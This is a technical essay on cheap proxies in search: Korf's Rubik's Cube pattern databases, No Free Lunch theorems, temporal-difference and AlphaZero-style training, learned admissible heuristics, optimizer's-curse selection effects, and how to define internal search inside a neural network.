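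Korf made two more tables, each covering six of the edge pieces and holding 42,577,920 entries. For any cube, the program looks up all three numbers and takes the largest. Adding them could overestimate the number of turns left, because one turn can bring both corners and edges closer to their places, and the sum would count that turn twice.

Building all three tables took about an hour. A\* would have needed too much memory for the main search, so Korf used IDA\*, which runs a series of depth-first searches. Each search abandons a path as soon as g + h exceeds a limit, and the limit rises until a search finds a solution.

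| Heuristic | Average value | Time for a full search to 18 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance of the edges, adapted to the cube | 5.5 | Over 250 years |
| Largest of the three table values | 8.878 | Under four weeks |

Korf's ten cubes needed between 16 and 18 turns. The easiest took 3.7 billion nodes and the hardest about a trillion. At 700,000 nodes per second, that is about an hour and a half for the easiest and 17 days for the hardest, so solving a single problem was enough to make up for the time spent building the tables. Korf reported a belief that 20 turns are enough for any cube. *CubeBench* (2025) states this as an established fact and uses the same kind of table to find optimal solutions.

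The tables benefit from merging as well as amortisation. They also separate a proxy from the search that produced it. The program finishes searching the simplified problem before it is given a cube, so it does none of that search while solving the cube.

### Korf's conjecture about table size

Korf proposed that the number of nodes t in the search is about n/m, where n is the number of states in the problem and m is the number of table entries. His argument was informal. If each state has about b successors, a typical solution has length log_b n, since that many moves are needed to reach n states. By the same reasoning, a typical table entry is about log_b m. If the heuristic shortens the search by that many levels, then

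t ≈ b^(log_b n − log_b m) = n/m.

For the cube this predicts 250 billion nodes, and the average over the ten problems was 353 billion. They are this close partly because two errors offset each other. First, the logarithm gives an average entry of about 7 for the corner table, but the actual average is 8.764, because different sequences of turns often lead to the same arrangement. Second, the heuristic shortens the search by less than its average value. With an average estimate of about 9, a full search to 17 turns should take about as many nodes as a blind search to 8 turns, which has 1.37 billion. It actually took 122 billion, because the search discards states with high estimates and spends most of its time on those with low ones.

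Holte (2014), in *Korf's Conjecture and the Future of Abstraction-based Heuristics*, examined Korf's later, more rigorously derived version of the conjecture. It replaces m with M = m/(1 + log_b m) and predicts that M × t stays constant. Holte checked this prediction against Korf's figures for 1,000 cubes, each searched to a depth of 12 turns.

| Pieces covered by the table | Entries, m | States expanded, t | M × t, in billions |
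|---|---|---|---|
| 6 corners | 14,696,640 | 20,918,500 | 41,722 |
| 6 edges | 42,577,920 | 8,079,408 | 44,222 |
| 8 corners | 88,179,840 | 3,724,861 | 40,752 |
| 7 edges | 510,935,040 | 670,231 | 39,191 |

The table size varies by a factor of 35, while the product varies by only 13%. Haslum and Helmert agree that the conjecture holds on average, but point to large variation between simplifications and between individual problems.

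If the conjecture holds, tables of practical size can't keep searches short as problems grow. A four-by-four sliding-tile puzzle has about 10¹³ states, and a five-by-five one has about 10²⁵. The product of table size and search time would therefore grow by a factor of about 10¹². If that increase were split evenly, the table would be a million times larger and the search would take a million times longer.

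Holte also found that the conjecture depends on assumptions that can fail. It requires the number of states with each heuristic value to grow exponentially with that value, and it treats table size as a measure of how much information the table holds. For example, in the Towers of Hanoi with five disks and three pegs, a table that records only how many disks are on each peg has 21 entries. But the heuristic depends only on how many disks are on the goal peg, so a table with 6 entries gives the same estimates. Some tables also contain unused entries. In one simplification of a block-stacking problem, only 89,400 of 1,310,720 entries corresponded to states that could occur.

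Some methods may scale better than the conjecture predicts. In the Towers of Hanoi, a program can divide the disks into groups, look up each group in the same table, and add the results. It can add them because each move shifts only one disk. Larger puzzles need more lookups but not a larger table. Researchers used a similar method on a puzzle about sorting a stack of pancakes by flipping part of it. Going from 20 pancakes to 40 increased the number of search nodes only 120-fold, while the number of possible stacks rose from 20! to 40!. Holte notes that a small neural network can replace most of a table if a separate list corrects the roughly 2% of entries that the network overestimates.

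### Why a proxy needs regularity

All these simplifications exploit some regularity in the problem, such as the fact that a move in the 8-puzzle shifts one tile by one square. Without any regularity, all search algorithms perform equally well on average, as Wolpert and Macready (1997) showed in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Their result applies to algorithms that evaluate one candidate answer at a time and use the scores so far to choose the next. It assumes that the sets of candidates and possible scores are finite, and that every assignment of scores to candidates is equally likely.

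This is because the observed scores carry no information about the others. Among all the assignments that match those scores, each possible score for an untested candidate appears equally often. An algorithm that looks for the highest score by moving toward better candidates therefore does no better, on average, than one that moves toward worse ones.

The theorem makes several assumptions beyond finite sets and equally likely assignments:

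- The algorithm learns about the problem only by evaluating complete candidates. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound because it uses the costs of partial solutions. A* uses them too, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.
- Only the sequence of scores counts toward performance. Igel, in *No Free Lunch Theorems*, points out that the time an algorithm spends choosing its next candidate doesn't matter, so the theorem can't tell us whether a proxy repays its cost.
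- Evaluating the same candidate again doesn't count as another step.

The theorem does not require all possible problems to be equally likely. Igel describes a sharper version for a restricted class of equally likely problems. All algorithms perform equally well on such a class if and only if it is *closed under permutation*, which means that shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives a problem in the class.

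Suppose one of four boxes contains a prize. If the prize could be in any of them, finding it takes 2.5 boxes on average, whatever order they are opened in. This class of possible locations is closed under permutation. If the prize is never in the fourth box, the class is no longer closed. Finding the prize then takes 2 boxes on average if the fourth box is opened last and 3 if it is opened first, so an algorithm that uses this regularity has an advantage.

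Most classes of problems aren't closed. With four candidates and two possible scores there are 65,535 non-empty classes, and by Igel's formula only 31 of them are closed. A simple restriction, such as a rule that the best candidate is never next to the worst, is enough to keep a class from being closed. But *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) notes that a class not being closed implies only that some two algorithms differ on some measure of performance, and the difference could be tiny.

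Success on one problem also doesn't guarantee success on similar ones. Igel cites a theorem about problems whose candidates are strings of n binary digits. If n = 30, there are about a billion candidates, and for any algorithm and any such problem, enormously many other problems differ from it in the scores of at most 1,024 candidates but give the algorithm at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the best candidate within 1,024 steps.

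Wolpert and Macready add that a problem's structure helps only if someone knows what it is and chooses an algorithm that uses it. In the four-box example, a person who knew only that one box was always empty, but not which one, would have no reason to prefer one order over another.

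## Learning proxies from experience

A programmer who derives a heuristic by relaxation has to understand the problem well enough to choose which constraint to drop. Chess has no obvious relaxation for predicting who will win, and Shannon's formula relied on piece values that chess players already used. A program can instead learn a proxy from examples. But each example seems to require the value of the target, which would take the program too long to compute.

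### Learning one estimate from another

Learning is still possible because the true values of neighbouring states constrain each other. The cheapest route from a state starts with some action and then follows the cheapest route from the next state. The cost-to-go therefore satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

h*(s) = min over a of [c(s,a) + h*(s′)], with h* = 0 at the goal,

where c(s,a) is the cost of action a in state s, and s′ is the state it leads to. In a finite problem with positive costs, where every state has a route to the goal, h* is the only function that satisfies this equation everywhere. A program can therefore detect errors without knowing any true cost. If its estimate for s doesn't match the estimates for the states after s, at least one of them is wrong.

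In games, the corresponding quantity is the *value function* V, which gives the expected outcome from each state under some way of playing. *Temporal-difference learning* adjusts an estimate of V after every step. When the program moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, it makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + V(s′) − V(s)].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate, r + V(s′), and the old one. The new estimate is usually better because part of it, r, is now known.

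The same update works with costs in place of rewards. For example, in a chain of three states, A → B → C, where C is the goal, the first step costs 3 and the second costs 4, so the true remaining costs are 7 from A and 4 from B. Every estimate starts at zero, and α is 0.5.

| Step taken | Target | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 + V(B) = 3 + 0 = 3 | V(A) = 0 | V(A) = 1.5 |
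| B to C | 4 + V(C) = 4 + 0 = 4 | V(B) = 0 | V(B) = 2 |

On the next walk, the target for A is 3 + 2 = 5, and V(A) rises to 3.25. After ten walks, the estimates are 6.95 for A and 4.00 for B. The cost of the second step affects the estimate for A through the estimate for B, so the program never has to add up the cost of a whole walk.

The same difference can train a program's choice of moves. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, use it in chess, where v(s) is the probability that the player to move wins plus half the probability of a draw. The advantage of a move is

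(1 − v(s′)) − v(s).

Since v(s′) is the opponent's value, the value to the player who moved is 1 − v(s′). If a position is worth 0.60 and a move leaves the opponent with 0.30, the advantage is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, and training makes that move more likely.

A table can hold estimates for three states, but not for every position in chess. Large problems need a function with adjustable weights, such as a neural network. Training changes the weights to bring the output for a state closer to its target, and each change also alters the estimates for other states. This lets the network evaluate positions it has never encountered, but it also introduces errors that nobody can predict.

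### From checkers to Stockfish

Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s learned from its own estimates. It adjusted the weights in its evaluation formula to bring a position's score closer to the score that a search from that position returned. In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon trained a neural network by temporal-difference learning on games against itself. It could compete with the strongest human players (Garrido Merchán, 2026, *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*).

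Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that games researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful until graphics processors made them practical around 2013. Speed matters because a search program evaluates a huge number of positions. Stockfish, generally considered the strongest chess program, uses a small network designed for fast evaluation. Its developers report that version 18 can search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which runs a larger network on a consumer graphics card, makes about 20,000 searches per second.

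Developers can also train a fast evaluator on the scores of a slow one. For version 19, Stockfish's developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions that they had scored with a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, another chess program. The fast network is a proxy for the slower one, which is a proxy for the result under perfect play.

### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions and choose moves, using a search to produce its training targets. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero.

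1. The network takes a position s and returns a probability P(s,a) for each legal move a, along with an estimate of the outcome. The part that produces the probabilities is the policy network, and the part that estimates the outcome is the value network.
2. The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search from s. When the search reaches a new position, the value network evaluates it, which replaces the random playout of the classical method.
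3. The program uses the number of visits to each move to choose one, then repeats the process for the other side until the game ends.
4. Training moves the policy network's probabilities towards the share of visits that each move received, and the value network's estimate towards the result of the game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) confirms that Leela uses these two targets.
5. The program plays new games with the updated network.

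The search chooses which move to examine next by the rule that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. It picks the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where Q(s,a) is the average value found below move a, N(s,a) is its number of visits, the sum covers all legal moves b, and c is a constant. Here is an invented position with three legal moves after 16 visits, with c = 1.

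| Move | P | N | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.22 = 0.72 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 |

The policy network gave A the highest probability, but the next visit goes to B because B's results have been better. Suppose B keeps doing well, and 600 visits are divided as 150, 420 and 30. The training targets π are the moves' shares of the visits, 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and the training loss is −Σ π ln P. The loss is 1.09 for the network's original probabilities and reaches its minimum of 0.75 when the network's probabilities match the targets. After training, the network gives B a higher probability from the start, so the next search can use more of its visits on the positions after B.

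The loop works because the search usually chooses better moves than the policy network alone. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) calls tree search a policy-improvement operator and measures the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement. If the policy alone averages 0.6 points per game out of 1 and adding search raises this to 0.8, the search has achieved half of the possible improvement.

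The policy network thus becomes a fast proxy for a slow search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a Leela training run that used 600 nodes per move, whereas the policy network needs only one forward pass. The searches take place during training, so their computation is spread over later uses of the network. Valtorta's theorem does not cover this case because it counts every search as part of solving the current problem.

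None of this shows that the policy network searches internally. The loss depends only on the network's output and the visit counts, so a network with enough stored patterns and a network that compared lines of play would have the same loss if they gave the same probabilities.

### How strong play is without external search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This gave 15.3 billion examples and would have taken a single computer about 24 years. They trained transformers to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after a given move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction.

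The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues also rated AlphaZero and a Leela network of the time, both with and without search.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

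The figures for value networks involve a one-ply search, in which the program evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the best move. Only the policy network chooses a move in a single forward pass.

Ruoss and colleagues argue that their network can't be memorising answers, since almost every new game contains positions that were not in the training data. This rules out a lookup table of whole positions, but not stored patterns, which also apply to new positions. They conclude that a transformer can learn an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The network approximates the search's results, but we can't infer from this whether it also approximates the steps that produce them.

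Leela's newer networks are stronger. Monroe and colleagues tested one with 191 million parameters, using a rating scale on which the largest network from 2024 kept its original rating of 2299. The new policy network reached 2374 and the value network 2466. The policy network also used only 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion for the 2024 network.

Some researchers call such play grandmaster level. For example, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses this label for BT4, a Leela network that won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues think the label goes beyond the evidence. The ratings come from fast online games or matches between programs, and nobody has tested these networks in the slow games needed to settle the claim.

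They also measured how often BT4's policy network solves forced-checkmate puzzles, where it has to choose a winning move in every position along the way.

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Solve rates decline partly because longer puzzles require more correct moves. But the first move also becomes harder to find, assuming that a mate that arises within a longer puzzle is about as hard as a separate puzzle of the same length. Under that assumption, the network finds the first move about 94% of the time in three-move mates, 83% in four-move mates and 58.0/77.2 = 75% in five-move mates. Either a limited internal search or stored patterns that fit long combinations less well would produce this pattern.

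External search still makes chess programs much stronger. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* had a rating of 1,658 with its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The gains shrank as the search grew, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. Leela, using search and one of the new networks, has beaten Stockfish in several tournaments, but *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 rating list that put Stockfish ahead, at 3,652 to 3,444.

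Visit counts are also an imperfect target for a network that will play without search. Miłosz and colleagues explain that the move with the most visits isn't always the best one for a player who can't search afterwards, and that a weaker player reaches different positions from those in the training games. They tried to correct this by training the network further on games it played against itself without search. Its rating rose by only 16.6 points in their best run, while its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81% in their main configuration. In a comparison run, they trained the same network on puzzles alone. Its overall puzzle accuracy, itself a proxy for playing strength, rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points.

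### Constructed networks that lose to shallow search

Garrido Merchán studied networks that were never trained. A language model wrote every weight from the rules of each game. The networks check for tactical conditions, such as a winning move or a threat to block, and score each possible move. On the standard boards for Connect Four and Othello, they won between 86% and nearly 100% of games against random play. They lost all 1,600 games against alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips branches that cannot affect the result. The search looked four plies ahead in Connect Four and three in Othello.

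Those opponents used their own evaluation formulas, so the 1,600 games alone can't separate the effects of search and a better evaluation. Garrido Merchán also reports that a player with the same evaluation as the constructed network, plus two plies of search, beat it in every game, which is better evidence that search made the difference. But the constructed networks contain only a few tactical rules, so their defeats don't show that a trained network like Leela's must be searching to play as well as it does.

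Results on smaller boards show that a network can play perfectly without internal search. On a Connect Four board with four columns and five rows, where three in a row wins, the network achieves the best possible result from all 104,399 unfinished positions. It uses its tactical rules and a list of 751 exceptions found by solving the game in advance. During play, it compares the current position with the stored exceptions and considers no future moves.

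A list of exceptions is practical only when a computer can enumerate the positions. Standard Connect Four has about 10¹³ positions, too many to enumerate, so the network had to rely on its rules alone. The rules did even worse in chess endgames that need long plans. With king and rook against king, the network gave checkmate in 84.9% of the positions where one move was enough, but it won only 0.57% of complete games. With a queen instead of a rook, it found every available one-move checkmate and won 9.13% of complete games.

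### Learned heuristics for puzzles

Learned estimates can also guide A*. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) presents a general tool for this. The user supplies a network and the rules of a problem, and DeepXube trains the network to estimate the cost-to-go. It can create practice problems by starting from a solved state and making random moves in reverse, such as pulling boxes in Sokoban instead of pushing them. The first problems are one move from the goal, and DeepXube can double the maximum number of moves each time it solves half of the problems.

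DeepXube searches for solutions and uses the states it expands as training examples. The target for each state comes from the Bellman equation:

h′(s) = min over a of [c(s,a) + h_old(s′)],

where h_old is an earlier copy of the network. The target is zero at the goal. Training reduces the average of (h′(s) − h(s))², and DeepXube replaces the old copy from time to time. As in the three-state chain, information about costs gradually spreads outward from the goal.

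A network takes much longer to evaluate than a simple formula. DeepXube saves time by taking many states off the frontier at once, so that a graphics processor can evaluate their successors together. It also offers Q* search, in which a single forward pass can estimate the cost of every action from a state without generating the successors first. It can also use a form of weighted A* that gives less weight to the cost so far.

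Learned estimates are not guaranteed to be admissible, so weighted A* loses its usual limit on solution cost. Suppose a network must give the same estimate for two equally common states whose true costs are 10 and 12. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is 11, which is too high for the first state.

Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, tried to restore admissibility by penalising overestimates more heavily. The loss for an estimate h and target y is

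(y − h)² if h ≤ y, and 100 × (h − y)² if h > y.

In the example with costs of 10 and 12, the best estimate is now about 10.02, which is much safer than 11 but still slightly too high. Sahay therefore also subtracts 0.1 from the Bellman targets and, after training, lowers all the estimates by an offset meant to cover the largest overestimate in a set of test states. The program uses a simple admissible heuristic, such as Manhattan distance, whenever it gives a higher value than the network.

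On the 8-puzzle, Sahay could check the estimates against the true costs.

| Heuristic | Estimates that were not too high | Average states expanded |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance | 100% | 17.5 |
| Network with ordinary squared error | 66% | 11.7 |
| Network with asymmetric loss and offset | 100% | 13.8 |

The ordinary network overestimated a third of the time, yet A* still found a shortest solution to every test puzzle. An overestimate causes harm only if it makes the search accept a longer route. It is also unclear how much search the adjusted network saves. According to the paper's abstract, A* expanded only 1.9% fewer states with the adjusted network than with Manhattan distance, but another table lists 17.7 expansions for the network, slightly more than for Manhattan distance.

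Even the larger reduction in expansions would probably not save time overall. The network takes 0.45 milliseconds per evaluation. By the accounting used for Kvarnström's heuristics, reducing expansions from 17.5 to 13.8 saves time only if each expansion takes at least 1.7 milliseconds, which is very slow for sliding a tile.

The offset is also flawed because Sahay used the number of random moves that produced each test state as a stand-in for the fewest moves needed to solve it. The fewest moves can be lower, so the method can miss overestimates, although Sahay argued that the stand-in makes the offset conservative. Suppose 10 random turns produce a cube that can be solved in 6, and the network estimates 8. The estimate passes the test because 8 is less than 10, even though it is 2 too high.

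This matters most for the two-by-two Rubik's Cube, where Sahay did not compute the true costs independently, so the reported admissibility of 100% is weak evidence. The adjusted network also solved fewer cubes than the ordinary one within a limit of 1,000 states, 58% compared with 74%. The evidence is stronger for a three-by-three version of Lights Out, a puzzle about switching off lights that affect their neighbours. Sahay checked all 512 states and found that the ordinary network overestimated the cost for 13.5% of them, while the adjusted network overestimated it for none.

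### Why choosing the highest estimate favours errors

Even if a proxy's errors average out to zero over all options, they usually don't over the options a program chooses, because the program tends to choose options that the proxy overrates. Suppose two moves are both worth 0, and a proxy independently rates each at +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher rating is −1 only if both ratings are −1, which happens a quarter of the time, so the higher rating is ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 1 = 0.5 on average.

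The effect grows with the number of options. Take ten equally good options whose estimates have independent errors from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest error is below x only if all ten are, which has probability Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x. The average of the largest error is therefore

∫ x · 10 · φ(x) · Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54,

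where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all values of x. The option that looks best appears about 1.54 standard deviations better than it is. With 100 options, the figure is about 2.5.

If the options are equally good, choosing any of them does no harm. The problem arises when a better option has a more reliable estimate. Suppose one move is worth 1 and the proxy rates it correctly, while nine others are worth 0 and have independent standard normal errors. The chance that at least one of the nine is rated above the good move is 1 − Φ(1)⁹, or about 79%, so a program that picks the highest estimate would usually choose a worse move.

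Learning can make these errors accumulate. Suppose the highest of ten estimates becomes the training target for the state before them, and the network learns the average target plus a new standard normal error. If this happens at three successive levels, with ten equally good options at each, the final target is on average about 4.6 too high. When the program minimises cost instead, the chosen estimates tend to be too low. They are then more likely to be admissible, but they also draw the search towards states that look closer to the goal than they are.

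AlphaZero's method limits the problem in two ways. Its value network learns from the results of finished games, so errors do not build up from one training target to the next. The search also visits an overestimated move more often, and the evaluations of later positions then lower that move's average. But if the network makes the same mistake in all those positions, more visits will not correct it.

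Selection can also inflate research results. Miłosz and colleagues warn that their gain of 16.6 Elo points is the largest from many training runs, so part of it may be luck. The 95% margin of error was 8.3 points, or a standard error of about 4.2. If the eight main versions they compared had been equally strong and their errors independent, the top scorer would have looked about 6 points stronger than it was.

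## Deciding what would count as search inside a network

Someone who says that a network searches could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

- Claim A: the network's output is a cheap proxy for the result of a search.
- Claim B: on the way to its output, the network computes other cheap proxies, such as an estimate of how safe a king is.
- Claim C: the network represents several alternatives and something of what would follow from each, scores them by those consequences, and the scores decide its output.

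Only claim C is internal search.

Claim A is often true by construction. Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess network to predict Stockfish's evaluations and call the result amortized planning, which correctly describes the source of the training targets. But claim A also fits Korf's tables for Rubik's Cube, where each entry is the result of a finished search and looking it up involves no searching.

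The difference between claims B and C is easier to see in symbols. Let x be the present position and aᵢ one of the legal moves. A network that searches computes

zᵢ = a representation of what would follow from aᵢ, and then vᵢ = e(zᵢ),

where e is some way of scoring consequences, and its output favours the move with the highest vᵢ. A network of stored patterns computes a score sᵢ = fᵢ(x) directly from features of the present position. Both end up with a number for every move. A policy network always does, so a list of scored moves doesn't establish claim C.

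Suppose a knight can take a pawn that a bishop defends. A searching network represents the bishop taking the knight and so gives the capture a low score. A network with the stored pattern "don't take defended pawns" gives it a low score too. If the bishop is pinned, meaning it can't move without exposing its own king, the capture may be good. The searching network finds no recapture, but the other network still gives the capture a low score unless it has another pattern for pinned defenders. With enough patterns, the two networks always agree, and they differ only in whether they compute the bishop's reply.

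A network can also represent the future without comparing options. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* gives the example of a guided missile that has a simple model of where its target is but probably steers by a formula. The missile has a goal as well as a model, yet it computes only one course. The equivalent in a network would be looking ahead along a single line of play.

### Why using a proxy can't be the definition

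Practical search programs depend on proxies that take little compute, but a program can search without them. Internal search therefore should not be defined as the use of proxies. Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest routes with h set to zero everywhere, which gives it no information about the distance to the goal. A computer can also play out every possible game of tic-tac-toe and score each one by its actual result.

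Using a proxy isn't sufficient for search either. A program that adds up the pieces on a chessboard and reports which side is ahead uses a proxy for the result under perfect play, without considering any moves. An image classifier combines many proxies. It may detect fur, whiskers and pointed ears, each of which is some evidence that the picture shows a cat. It also scores several possible labels for the picture, such as "cat" and "dog", and reports the highest, but it doesn't work out what would follow from choosing one. Hubinger and colleagues likewise say that image classifiers are in general not optimizers.

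Behaviour can't replace the proxy criterion. Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe. A program that follows such rules would never lose, and neither would one that searches every possible game. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about tests that score only final answers, because shortcuts can produce the same answers as a search.

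### What a limited number of steps forces

A better argument for connecting proxies with internal search is that a forward pass allows only limited computation. A network that searches during one pass on a hard problem would therefore have to save computation, just as a search program does.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures one side of this limit. It treats a network as a circuit of simple operations and counts the operations on the longest path from input to output. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so a layer's multiplications together count as one step. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs. For a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output, the count is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. For Google's Gemma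 3 language models, the count ranges from 4,490 steps in the smallest to 11,662 in the largest, at the maximum input length. These are upper bounds, since a shallower circuit might compute the same function.

With thousands of steps available, minimax in a network is limited more by the number of positions than by the number of steps. By this way of counting, finding the highest of 30 numbers takes only five steps, so passing scores back up a chess tree takes about five steps per ply. The Leela network with 191 million parameters uses 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move. If representing and scoring one position took 1,000 of them (an invented figure, and probably a low one), the network could cover 7.6 million positions. That is enough for the roughly 30⁴ = 810,000 positions four plies ahead, but not for the 24.3 million five plies ahead, and a checkmate in five moves is nine plies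 deep.

A selective search visits far fewer positions, but the number of sequential steps matters more. A* has to finish one expansion before it can select which path to extend next. Even at one step per expansion, 12,000 expansions would exceed the bound for the largest Gemma 3 model.

The argument then goes as follows.

1. One forward pass has a fixed limit on its operations and on how many can follow one another.
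2. On a hard problem, following every alternative to its end would exceed at least one of these limits.
3. A network that compares alternatives must therefore abandon some of them early, or never start on them.
4. To treat those alternatives better than chance would, it needs a quantity that it can compute within the limits and that carries information about how they would have ended. Such a quantity is a cheap proxy.

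Much depends on what counts as "hard". Finding a checkmate in two moves requires searching only three plies, or about 27,000 positions, and the rules of chess determine exactly whether a position is checkmate. A large enough network could in principle search all of these positions without a proxy.

The argument also assumes that no shortcut gives the exact answer in a few steps. Complexity theory has results about such shortcuts. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem parallel if it can be solved by a circuit whose width grows as a power of the input's size and whose depth grows only as a power of the logarithm of that size. It calls all other problems *inherently serial*. Networks with a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision and reasonable width can solve only a subset of the parallel problems, known as TC⁰. For example, according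 to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, as in a shell game, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it.

Liu and colleagues prove that a network can't always avoid the difficulty by settling for an approximate answer. They construct decision problems in which even choosing nearly optimal actions is inherently serial. But they built these problems for the proof, and they grant that other serial problems may have parallel approximations that are good enough in practice. The results also concern the worst case and inputs of growing size. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so no theorem of this kind rules out a shallow circuit for ordinary chess. A giant lookup table would work in principle, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tables only by limiting the size of the circuit. The argument for chess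 therefore rests on estimates like the ones above and on nobody having found a shortcut.

The limit also applies only to a single forward pass. A *recurrent* network feeds its activations back into itself, so it can take more steps by running for longer. A language model that writes out its reasoning can also take more steps, because it reads its own earlier words in each new pass, but a search in the written text isn't hidden inside the network.

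Even if all these assumptions hold, it follows only that a network uses proxies if it searches on a hard problem. A network that uses proxies may not be searching, because networks that don't search face the same limits and also have to rely on quantities they can compute quickly. Suppose that 95% of searching chess networks and 95% of non-searching ones contain a count of the pieces. Finding such a count in a network then doesn't change the odds that it searches. A proxy would be evidence of search only if it were of a kind that non-searching networks rarely contain, such as a score for a position that isn't on the board.

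### Rival definitions

Claim C is close to the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, who also require several possible outputs or plans and a way of scoring them. They also define search by a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. But they require the system to represent its objective explicitly, and claim C doesn't. Shannon's chess program chooses moves by adding up pieces, which is a stand-in for winning. A network might similarly compare future positions by a learned score without separately representing an objective. It would satisfy claim C, but someone worried about its objective would still have to work out what the score favours. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that there was no general and precise definition of "optimizer".

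NicholasKees and janus worry about defining search too narrowly. They describe search as narrowing a large space of candidates to one, and measure the narrowing in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Suppose a chess player must choose one plan from 1,024, which takes ten bits, and only eight of the plans deal with a threat to the queen. Noticing the threat supplies seven of the bits, and comparing the remaining eight plans supplies the other three. An experimenter who looked only for candidate plans would miss most of the narrowing.

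Another way to reduce the work is to describe the problem more compactly. Chess masters remember positions from real games by grouping pieces into familiar formations, which doesn't help them much with random arrangements. A network might likewise compare formations or types of plan where a programmer would compare moves. NicholasKees and janus add that more compact representations should be harder to tell from noise.

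The alternatives in claim C should therefore include threats, partial plans and groups of moves. A test that measured only how much a network narrows the possibilities would also count an image classifier as search, since a classifier reduces an enormous number of possible pictures to one label, as NicholasKees and janus note. Claim C requires a comparison of consequences, so it excludes the classifier.

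johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, objects to the picture of search as producing complete candidates and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store doesn't imagine dozens of complete trips. If time is short and shops are plentiful, they look for a gap in the calendar and then pick a shop near wherever they will be. A* doesn't compare complete routes either, since it builds them up from partial ones. johnswentworth instead defines general-purpose search as a process that accepts a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. A search of this kind is *retargetable*: give it a different goal and it will plan for that one.

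In the discussion of the essay, Oliver Sourbut objected that this definition seems to include solving a system of equations by inverting a matrix, which gives the answer directly. Sourbut prefers to reserve "search" for algorithms that make proposals and then weigh them, which is nearly claim C. A network that ran a full tree search but could only try to win at chess would be searching according to claim C, but its range of goals would be too narrow for johnswentworth's definition. His definition suits the question of how widely a capability could be applied, but it suits the present question less well because it describes inputs and outputs.

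A different objection is that there is no sharp line to draw. Demski distinguishes *selection*, which tries out options and gets feedback on each, from *control*, which must do well on its only attempt. A thermostat is a controller, while a chess program is both, since it has to play one real game well and does so by trying out moves in its search tree. If evaluating an option took no computation, a program could check every option and output the best. As the computation needed grows without limit, the program can no longer try anything out, leaving only control.

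A proxy that takes little compute makes it possible to select among options when evaluating them in full would take too much. But a good enough proxy makes selection unnecessary. For example, a route planner with a perfect heuristic can go straight to the goal. A network that plays well without external search might therefore be comparing many lines of play with a mediocre evaluation, or its evaluation might be so good that it hardly needs to compare any.

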